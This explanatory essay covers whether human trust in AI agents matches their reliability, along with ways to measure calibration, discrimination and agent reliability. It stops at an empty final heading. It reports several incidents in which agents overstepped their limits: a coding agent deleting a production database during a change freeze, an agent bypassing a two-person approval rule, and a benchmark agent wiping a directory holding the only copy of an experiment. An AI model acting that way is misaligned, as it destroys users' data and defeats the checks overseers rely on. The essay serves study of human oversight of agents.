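# Does human trust in AI agents match their reliability, and can shared understanding between people and machines be measured?

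## What do trust, reliability and a mental model mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps on someone's behalf. It can return text, as a chatbot does, but it can also edit files, send email, run programs or spend money, and it chooses most of these steps itself. Software developers adopted agents early. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 31% of developers reported using them, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 found 59%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, cites both figures. Few users can follow everything an agent does, so most have to judge how far to depend on it. Psychologists and engineers began studying such judgements decades ago, with autopilots and factory controllers, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

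Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that exports reports. The agent edits two files and starts the tests, which stop because the disk is full. It then asks for her permission to run a command. She can see that the command deletes something, but she doesn't understand the options or the path well enough to say exactly which files it would delete. Wu and colleagues describe this kind of pause as typical of work with agents.

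Her trust is her willingness to depend on the agent, based on what she expects it to do. It is an attitude, so nobody could see it by watching her screen. Her reliance is what she does next, whether she approves the command, looks up the path, changes the command or refuses it. The agent's reliability is how consistently it does this sort of task correctly and within its limits, under the conditions in which she uses it. It doesn't depend on her opinion of the agent. Her mental model is her picture of how the agent works, which she uses to predict what it will do. It might include a belief such as "it only deletes files that it made itself".

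Her trust in the agent and what she does often don't match. She may approve the command despite trusting the agent very little, because the fix is due in ten minutes. Or she may trust it a good deal and still look up the path, because the machine holds customer data. The phrase "within its limits" matters in the definition of reliability because an agent that fixes the bug but wipes a colleague's files along the way has completed the task, yet nobody should call it reliable.

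Non-researchers seem to find it hard to separate trust from reliability. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK fifteen outputs each from a system that classifies skin lesions. For each output, they asked participants how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was likely to be. Participants struggled to tell the three apart, so a questionnaire about trust may partly measure guesses about accuracy.

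### Where the definitions come from

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a paper about companies, not machines. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) argued that companies had begun to hand work to self-directed teams, which managers cannot watch directly, so trust has to take the place of supervision. The paper defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the first, and it holds whether or not the first can monitor or control the second.

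Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires vulnerability. If the developer runs the agent on a disposable copy of her project, where it can't reach anything of value, she can let it delete anything because she has almost nothing to lose. Mayer and colleagues would call that cooperation without trust. They also distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. In their model, a person decides whether to act by weighing her trust against the risk she perceives.

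*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the concept of trust to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or an automated system) will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they could come to harm. The paper borrows a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

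One tradition treats trust as a willingness to depend, and the other treats it as an attitude. The two can diverge when the stakes change. If the next command touches the live customer database, the developer may become less willing to depend on her agent even though her opinion of it hasn't changed. In both traditions, trust is different from the act of depending, so a count of approved commands is a poor measure of trust.

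People can rely on automation too much or too little. The standard terms for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew the aircraft into a crash. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

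Overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's reliability warrants, tends to produce misuse. Undertrust tends to produce disuse. The aim that Lee and See set for designers is accordingly "appropriate reliance", and more trust is an improvement only where there was too little before. (How to measure the match between trust and reliability is a question with its own statistics.)

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to a party that seems to act by its own will, and they based trust on that party's ability, integrity and benevolence. A paper-mill controller has no benevolence, so Lee and See based trust in automation on performance (what the automation does and how well it has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the developer, performance is the agent's record on earlier bugs. Process might be the fact that it runs the tests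 before and after every change. Purpose is what the company behind it built it to do, and for whom. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See expect trust with several bases to be sturdy and trust with a single basis to be fragile. If that holds for AI agents, a developer who knows only her agent's good record may abandon it after one bad deletion.

A more basic objection to matching trust to reliability is that it requires a right answer. We can say that someone trusts a system too much only if we know how good the system is, which means knowing which of its outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which fork of the trail to take. The tool recommends the shorter path, and it is in fact shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on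 the wet ground and injures his head. There is no good answer to whether he trusted the tool too much, because the length of the path was not all that mattered. Benk and Sokol also point out that relying on an AI is only one way to deal with uncertainty, since the hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

They hold that the idea of well-placed trust suits problems with known goals and known options, but that researchers have applied it well beyond those. People give agents some tasks that are close to this kind of problem, such as fixing a bug that makes a test fail, and others that are not, such as "improving" a program.

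### What changes when the system acts

Most of the older research on trust studied systems that advise. A program suggests a diagnosis or a route, and a person decides what to do with the suggestion. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, observe that this literature assumed the user was present for every output, because the user still had to take any action. A user can reject a bad recommendation before it does damage, but an agent may finish acting before the user has anything to reject. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, therefore treat delegating a whole task as different from taking advice. The 289 American adults in their survey often wanted to leave much of the execution to the AI and keep the final decision for themselves.

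The user must then judge whether the agent should have taken the action at all, as well as whether the result is correct. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates from one department complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages. Trust was lowest, at 3.10 on a five-point scale, when the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, and the wish that it should ask before acting was strongest there, at 4.65. A task with higher stakes, checking which file to hand in as a final assignment, did not produce the same reaction, apparently because students could verify the answer. Some students were unhappy with actions whose results they had rated as successful, because the agent had not first shown them what it was about to do. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret".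 The sample is too small and narrow to show how common it is, but a test that scores only the correctness of the output would miss it.

The same piece of work can also call for different evidence, depending on who looks at it and when. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that repairs a failing test. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it has a fair chance of catching a mistake. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle error may stay hidden until the program fails while customers are using it. Even a careful review of the patch would not show everything the agent did. Wu and colleagues stress that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

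The length of a task also matters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on benchmark tasks in programming, computer use and science. The programming runs averaged 28 steps and the computer-use runs 33, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the error. Because these are benchmark tasks, the percentages do not carry over directly to daily work. One run, however, looks much like the developer's situation. The agent hit a full disk, cleared the largest directory it could find, and finished the job. The test counted the task as solved, even though that directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment and weeks of computation were lost.

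How much a person can do about an AI's mistake depends heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported incidents, and they open with three. In 2023 a journalist spent two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot while it declared its love for him, and he could have closed the window at any moment. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on all changes, and he found out afterwards. In the same year Amazon's agent Kiro was given a bug to fix. It inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never dealt with the agent.

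Incident databases include only incidents that became public, so they cannot show how often such incidents happen. They do support defining reliability as a property of an agent in its setting, including its permissions and checkpoints. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between one point of human involvement and the next. A score for the underlying model is therefore not enough to establish an agent's reliability.

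### Why trust leads to the question of shared concepts

A user who cannot inspect each step has to approve or refuse based on a prediction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, concerns a form of control that requires prediction even earlier. People set an agent's guardrails in advance, for cases where they cannot realistically supervise it as it runs, so they have to foresee actions that the agent has not yet chosen.

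Practitioners predict what their agents will do from partial knowledge. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They mostly understood what they could observe, such as outputs, changes to files and logs. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still not do what the user intended.

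Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, put the link between prediction and trust into a formula. The person has in mind several possible models of the agent, each with some probability of being the true one. She also has a "contract", a standard that she expects the agent's work to meet. The probability she gives to the agent meeting it is

P(contract met) = Σ P(contract met | M) × P(M)

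where the sum runs over every model M that she considers possible. Her trust rises with this probability. It is appropriate when her probability equals the agent's real chance of meeting the contract.

As an invented example, suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent deletes only temporary files, in which case the command is safe 99 times in 100. She gives the other 20% to the possibility that it deletes the largest files, which she thinks would be safe half the time. Her estimate of the chance that the command is safe is therefore 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89. In fact, the agent deletes files that nobody has opened for a month, which happens to be safe on her machine 89 times in 100. Her trust is appropriate by the definition, even though she is wrong about how the agent chooses which files to delete.

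A person can therefore trust a machine correctly without understanding it. A long record of good results can justify that trust, and Lee and See thought trust matters most where a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. They would probably have objected to Zahedi and colleagues' equation as psychology, because it models people as ideal updaters of probabilities. Lee and See held that trust is ultimately an emotional response and that accounts based on calculation overstate how much people calculate. The equation is more convincing as a standard for judging trust than as a description of how people come to trust.

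People can also understand an agent without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Staff can predict his behaviour perfectly, so they bring him no bad news. Likewise, a developer who knew that her agent always clears the largest directory would understand it well enough not to let it.

The two are worth studying together, even though either can exist without the other, because a good record covers only situations like the ones in it. The developer has seen this agent fix forty bugs but has never seen it deal with a full disk. There she must rely on her mental model, which she builds from her own concepts, such as "temporary", "unused" and "safe to delete". If the agent tells her that it will remove temporary files, she assumes it means the same files she would. Forty bug fixes may never have tested that assumption. If she uses "temporary" for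 files that a program can make again, and the agent uses it for any large folder with no recent changes, they will agree about nearly every folder on the disk but disagree about the one that holds the finished experiment.

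## How can we tell whether trust is well placed?

To find out whether the developer trusts her agent too much, a researcher needs a measure of her trust, a measure of the agent's reliability and a rule for comparing them. Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people how much they trust the machine. Researchers can instead watch what people do with the machine's work and infer how much they depend on it.

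### Asking people and watching them

The most popular questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. A person rates twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers often score it by reversing the unfavourable ratings and averaging all twelve.

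Using that single score assumes that distrust is just low trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system performed well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A statistical model with one factor fitted people's ratings poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though one of the three main fit indices still missed its target. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

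McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found much the same two groups of statements, but they warn that the split could come from the wording alone, since one group contains all the unfavourable items. They still consider the single score usable, but two scores seem safer for agents. A developer may be confident that her agent will fix the bug but wary of what it will do with her passwords, and averaging those opinions would suggest she has moderate trust in both.

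McGrath and colleagues also cut the scale down to three statements, on whether the person feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it, so that researchers can repeat it during a task. None of the three covers integrity, because the integrity items did less well in the statistical selection. This omission matters for agents, which can do a job well and still overstep their limits. Some newer scales cover more. Ventura and colleagues used the Trust in AI Scale, which has separate parts for ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance. They also used a test called TOAST, which separately measures how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs.

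A questionnaire of this kind can't establish by itself that trust is well placed, because the points on its scale don't correspond to success rates. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and a user's trust score is 5 out of 7, we can't tell whether she trusts it too much.

Behaviour is easier to compare with results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The simplest measures are how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer, but both ignore whether the AI was right. Two better measures use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who started wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. "Relative self-reliance"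 is how often people who started right kept their answer despite wrong advice. These measures exclude cases of initial agreement because the AI may not have influenced the final choice. If a person gives a wrong answer, sees the same answer from the AI and keeps it, the older measures count that as over-reliance.

These better measures require the person to give an answer before she sees the AI's, and users of agents rarely do. The developer does not write her own bug fix before she reads the agent's. That leaves only a record of what she accepted, changed or refused, and such records are ambiguous. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, points out that logs show what users say next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions. If the developer accepts a patch and then spends an hour testing it, the log may contain only the acceptance.

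### Why the two kinds of measure disagree

People who say they trust a machine more do not reliably depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In one case from the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

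The relation between trust and reliance can even change direction within one set of data. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people who trusted the system more agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.425 over all participants). But within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two groups and a statistically insignificant −0.17 in the third. This can happen when the groups differ in both trust and agreement. A researcher who looked only at the pooled figure would conclude that people who trust the system more rely on it more, which was not true within any of the groups.

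McGrath and colleagues found a close link between people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. In their first two studies, models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in that intention. Participants rated their trust and intentions after reading a short description of an AI product, and didn't have to act on either. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend.

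People's trust ratings can disagree with their behavior for several reasons. Rating an agent takes little effort, whereas checking its work takes more, so people may skip the check despite their doubts. Questionnaires also usually measure trust in the system in general, whereas people decide whether to accept a particular piece of work. People also rely on machines for reasons other than competence. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students thought AI was shallow and weak at mathematics and trusted human experts more, but they relied on AI more, partly because turning to a person involved social barriers.

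Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study that measures only reliance does not measure trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate. Both are right, and the choice of measure depends on the purpose. A bad command does damage when a developer approves it, whatever she thinks of the agent, so measures of harm have to start from what she does.

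### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration compares how much a person trusts an agent overall with how often the agent succeeds. If the acceptance rate stands in for trust, the calibration gap is

calibration gap = acceptance rate − success rate

A positive gap means that the person accepts too much, a negative gap that she accepts too little, and zero is perfect calibration. Discrimination is her ability to tell good work from bad, case by case:

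discrimination = acceptance rate on correct work − acceptance rate on incorrect work

The score is 1 for someone who accepts all the correct work and rejects the rest, and 0 for someone whose choices are unrelated to whether the work is correct.

Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right. Ann accepts all 100 results. Ben knows that the success rate is 70%, so he accepts 70 results, but he picks them at random. Cleo also accepts 70, of which 65 are correct. A decision is right if it accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work.

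| | Correct work accepted | Incorrect work accepted | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 | 30 | +0.30 | 0 | 70 |
| Ben (expected) | 49 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Cleo | 65 | 5 | 0 | 0.76 | 90 |

Ben's calibration is perfect, and he does worse than Ann. By accepting at random he expects to let through 21 of the 30 failures and throw away 21 good results. Cleo has the same acceptance rate and makes 32 more right decisions than he does. A little algebra shows where they come from. With success rate *s*, acceptance rate *a* and discrimination *d*,

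share of right decisions = *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*d*

The first two terms give the share of decisions a person would get right by accepting at random, which for both Ben and Cleo is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The last term is what discrimination adds, which is 0.32 for Cleo. If someone cannot discriminate at all and the agent is right more than half the time, she makes the most right decisions by accepting everything, as Ann does, and fewer if she matches her acceptance rate to the agent's success rate.

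Ann's policy looks much less sensible when mistakes lose points. Suppose accepting a correct result scores 1, accepting an incorrect one scores −10, and rejecting any result scores 0. Ann's total is 70 − 300 = −230, Ben's expected total is 49 − 210 = −161, and Cleo's is 65 − 50 = +15. Someone who rejected everything would score 0, better than Ann or Ben, despite a calibration gap of −0.70. Under this scoring, accepting a result raises the expected total only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A person who can't tell correct results from incorrect ones should therefore reject everything from an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, even if she knows that figure exactly.

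Ann could also check the results before accepting them. If she could verify any result with certainty, and each check subtracted 0.5 from her total, she could check all 100, accept the 70 good ones and finish with 70 − 50 = +20, which is more than Cleo gets by judgement alone. With agents, the practical question is often whether to check, and a measure that records only acceptance and rejection leaves this out.

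Both measures have weaknesses. The calibration gap uses acceptance to measure trust, but the two can differ. If Ann said she expected 70 results to be correct, her expectation would be perfectly calibrated even though her acceptance rate is 30 points too high. Discrimination is hard to estimate for a good agent because there are few failures to measure it on. If the agent fails twice in 100 tasks, the acceptance rate on incorrect work is based on only two cases, and catching one of them by luck changes the rate by 50 points.

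Researchers also use the words differently. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe trust as perfectly calibrated when a person can tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong, which is what discrimination means here. They measure miscalibration as the reward a team lost by not making the best decision each time. The best possible total in the example is 70, so by their measure Ann is 300 away from perfect calibration, Ben 231 and Cleo 55. Two researchers can therefore both report "better calibrated trust" when one has corrected an acceptance rate and the other has helped people spot errors.

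### Comparing people with a rational decision maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, worked out how to separate those two kinds of improvement. In their set-up, a person has her own answer and the AI's answer and has to choose one. They count reliance only where the two differ, since otherwise there is nothing to choose. They then calculate four average scores, using whatever payoffs apply to the task:

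- The baseline, R₀, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it.
- The benchmark, R, is the score of a perfectly rational decision maker who sees the same information as the person and makes the best choice in each case.
- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the score of a rational decision maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does, but who picks the best cases in which to do so.
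- B is what the person actually scored.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that a person could gain by judging case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, suppose that rejecting the AI's work leads to a fallback worth 0. The baseline, rejecting everything, is then worth 0, and the benchmark is worth 70 if the information is good enough to identify every failure. Each loss is divided by the difference between the two, 70. Ann accepts everything, so she has no cases to choose between, and her loss of 300/70, or about 4.3, is all reliance loss. Ben's loss of 231/70, or 3.3, and Cleo's of 55/70, or 0.79, are all discrimination loss.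 Anyone with a total above 1 would have done better by rejecting everything.

The benchmark depends on what the person could see. If 5 of the 30 failures look exactly like successes, even a perfect judge has to accept them along with the good work, and the best attainable total falls from 70 to 20. Cleo's 15 is then close to the best possible. Guo and colleagues face this problem in real data, where almost every case is unique and nobody knows how much a perfect reasoner could have inferred from it. They calculate an upper bound on the benchmark by assuming that each case reveals its own outcome, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together. Their main analyses use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

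The method changed the interpretation of some well-known experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These people needed help telling which of the AI's answers were wrong, and a general warning to trust it less would have done little for them.

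In another experiment (Lai and Tan, 2019), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that even a perfectly rational decision maker would have gained almost nothing by consulting the human answers. So the study could not have shown people and AI together doing much better than the AI alone, however well people judged.

The framework's main limit for agents is that it covers only a choice between two answers, while the developer can also edit the agent's command, try it on a copy or ask a question first. Guo and colleagues also admit that discrimination loss mixes two errors, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself.

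Comparing participants with a rational decision maker is fair only if they had the information that such a decision maker would need. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

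Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts delays, and participants lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is late or pass up one that is on time. They know that the AI is 80% accurate, and they see a "confidence" figure for each flight. They don't know how often flights are late, and they haven't been told exactly what the figure means. Suppose that people who also see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions. Even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right choice, so the researchers can't call this over-reliance, as they would like to.

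Even with full information, a person can lose points in four ways, according to Hullman and colleagues. She may start with a wrong idea of how common failures are, misread what is on the screen, change her mind too much or too little, or believe the right thing and still choose badly. She may also have misunderstood the task. If nobody told Ann that a failure loses ten times as many points as a success gains, her score of −230 is evidence of a bad briefing rather than terrible judgement.

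### Whether trust has the right cause

Ann, Ben and Cleo's scores depend on which results they accepted, not on why. A person's trust can match an agent's reliability by accident, like that of the developer whose estimate of 0.89 was correct although she was wrong about how the agent chose files. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a contract that the AI is expected to keep, as Zahedi and colleagues do. They call the AI trustworthy if it can keep this contract, and they call a person's trust warranted only if that ability causes the trust.

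They illustrate this with a system that has an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the interface is some guide to the system's quality. But if a user trusts the system because of its interface, her trust would stay the same if somebody replaced the model with a worse one. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails.

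The definition suggests a test. Researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system is (by handicapping it, improving it or substituting one that is always right), and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. With an agent, one could put a weaker model behind the same interface and check whether the developer's trust fell after another fifty bugs.

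Scharowski and colleagues' experiment comes close to such a test, and people passed it easily. Whether the system performed well or failed accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores. But the failures were absurd, and everybody could recognise them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a more discouraging result. When participants got no feedback on whether the advice was right, their ratings still responded somewhat to the assistant's quality, but their reliance did not. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, their attitude was partly warranted, but their reliance was not. Users of agents are often in the same position, because a hidden mistake gives them no feedback until much later.

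The test detects whether trust changes when reliability changes, but not whether trust was at the right level to begin with. If an agent's success rate drops from 70% to 50% and a user's expectation drops from 95% to 75%, the user has responded to the change but trusted the agent too much throughout. A full assessment therefore also needs to measure calibration and discrimination.

Jacovi and colleagues agree with Mayer and colleagues that there is no trust without risk, and add that the person must be aware of the risk. An experiment that asks people whether they trust an AI on a trivial task, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, does not measure trust. This casts doubt on much of the evidence. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, and many gave them tasks that had little to do with their expertise.

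### Tasks without a right answer

All of these methods except the questionnaires need somebody to know which results were correct. Benk and Sokol, who imagined the hiker in the fog, argue that trust calibration requires this and two other conditions, and that many real decisions don't meet them. The second condition is a stable benchmark, but working with an AI can change what a person believes or wants, and so change the standard by which she judges it. The third is a fixed problem, with its goals and options settled in advance.

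Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between "small worlds" and "large worlds". In a small world, people know all the possible outcomes and either know the probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a large world, they don't know all the outcomes, or even everything relevant about the present. The standard theory of rational choice, in which people update probabilities and maximise expected value, covers only small worlds. Savage, who wrote one of its founding texts, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it beyond them. Benk and Sokol believe that experimenters often simplify large-world problems until they have a right answer, which removes most of the difficulty.

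One reply is that trust calibration only needs a better formalisation, such as Guo and colleagues' version, which includes the payoffs and information that the crude version ignores. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only when the decision problem is already settled, because it assumes known payoffs, rational updating and a best possible score. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' finding that most experiments are underspecified, but they object to Hullman and colleagues' requirement that researchers specify the problem fully before calling anyone's decision flawed. Benk and Sokol think this would exclude the situations of most interest.

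Benk and Sokol are right on the narrow point. The totals for Ann, Ben and Cleo exist only because we decided that a failure should subtract 10, and no formula could have supplied that number. Hullman and colleagues would not necessarily disagree, since their rule limits what researchers may conclude and leaves them free to study anything. But the objection proves less about agents than it seems to, because most agent tasks combine parts that have a right answer with parts that don't. Following Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract, a researcher can list what a user trusts an agent to do and ask whether each item has a right answer, instead of asking whether the user's trust is calibrated.

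For the bug in the export program, most items have a definite answer, such as whether the reports export and whether the agent stayed in the project folder. The same is true of booking the cheapest direct flight on a given date. The user doesn't need to know the answer at the time, as long as somebody can establish it later. For tasks like these, the objection has little force, and calibration and discrimination are reasonable measures.

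An email to a professor is harder to judge. We can check whether it went to the right address with the right attachment, but the student and the professor may disagree about whether it struck the right tone or should have been sent at all. Similarly, we can check the citations in a research summary, but not the choice of what to leave out. Personal and moral advice is even harder to judge. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, accepts that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer.

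In long projects, the benchmark for judging an agent's work tends to move. Suppose the developer asks for a simple page of sales figures, and the agent builds an elaborate one with forecasts. After a week she has come to like the forecasts. The agent didn't follow her original request, but it satisfied her present wishes, partly because its own work changed them. An acceptance rate can't distinguish this from giving her what she wanted in the first place.

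Even a well-defined task can become open-ended halfway through. Fixing the bug was a small-world problem until the disk filled up. The agent then had to decide which of the developer's files mattered, which nobody had asked it to do, and her earlier acceptances had concerned a different question. Some limits still apply in such cases, such as "Do not destroy the only copy of anything". Whether an agent respects that limit has a right answer whatever the task, and researchers can test whether people know when it will. So the objection applies mainly to trust in an agent's judgement about what is worth doing, and leaves measures of trust in its limits largely intact.

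For that part, Benk and Sokol would judge the process rather than the outcome. They would ask whether the person framed the problem in a way that reflected her goals and chose a sensible way of deciding. They concede that this is difficult. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success while he is being treated for a head injury.

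## How reliable are AI agents?

The agent that Ann, Ben and Cleo used got 70 of 100 tasks right, and all their scores depended on that figure. Testers of real agents usually report a similar figure, the share of benchmark tasks the agent solved. A user who matched her trust to that figure could still badly misjudge an agent, because agents with the same accuracy can perform very differently on long or repeated tasks.

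Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, the steps are independent of each other, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance that it completes a 20-step task is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.5% of its steps right.

Real agents don't follow this calculation exactly. They repair some of their mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. If that rate held here, the chance of success would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.305, or about 0.55. But mistakes also cause further mistakes, as when an agent misreads a file at step 3 and builds on the misreading for the rest of the run. The 36% figure is therefore not a reliable forecast, but the calculation explains why an agent that rarely makes mistakes on short tasks can often fail at long ones.

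Repeating a task lowers the chance that every run succeeds. If an agent fails at random in 10% of runs, and a developer needs the task done on five nights in a row, the chance that all five runs succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Another agent with 90% accuracy might do nine of her ten nightly jobs correctly every time and always fail at the tenth. Once she has found the job it fails at, she can do that one herself and leave the other nine to the agent. With the agent that fails at random, she has to keep checking all ten.

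### Measuring more than accuracy

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors look at more than the average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies their approach to AI agents. It divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how much harm its failures cause). The paper measures these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Predictability depends on the agent's assessment of its own work, which raises separate problems, discussed in the last subsection.

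For consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of runs that succeed, *p*. Then

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. It also scores 1 if the agent fails every time, because the metric concerns repeatability and ignores success. (An early preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so its consistency figures are out of date.)

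An agent can succeed in two runs by taking different steps, which makes it harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare how often each type of action occurs in a pair of runs. They also compare the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's. Another metric measures how much the cost and running time vary.

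Robustness is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75. The paper tests rewording with five paraphrases of every task. It also tests what happens when the agent's tools fail, with faults injected at a fixed probability of 20%, and when details of the software around it change, such as the names of data fields or the format of dates.

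For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and marks any broken rules as low, medium or high in severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

An agent that wiped a customer database in one task out of 100 and otherwise behaved perfectly would score 0.99. Because averages hide such rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions. The overall score therefore does not measure whether an agent stays within its limits.

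### Has reliability kept up with capability?

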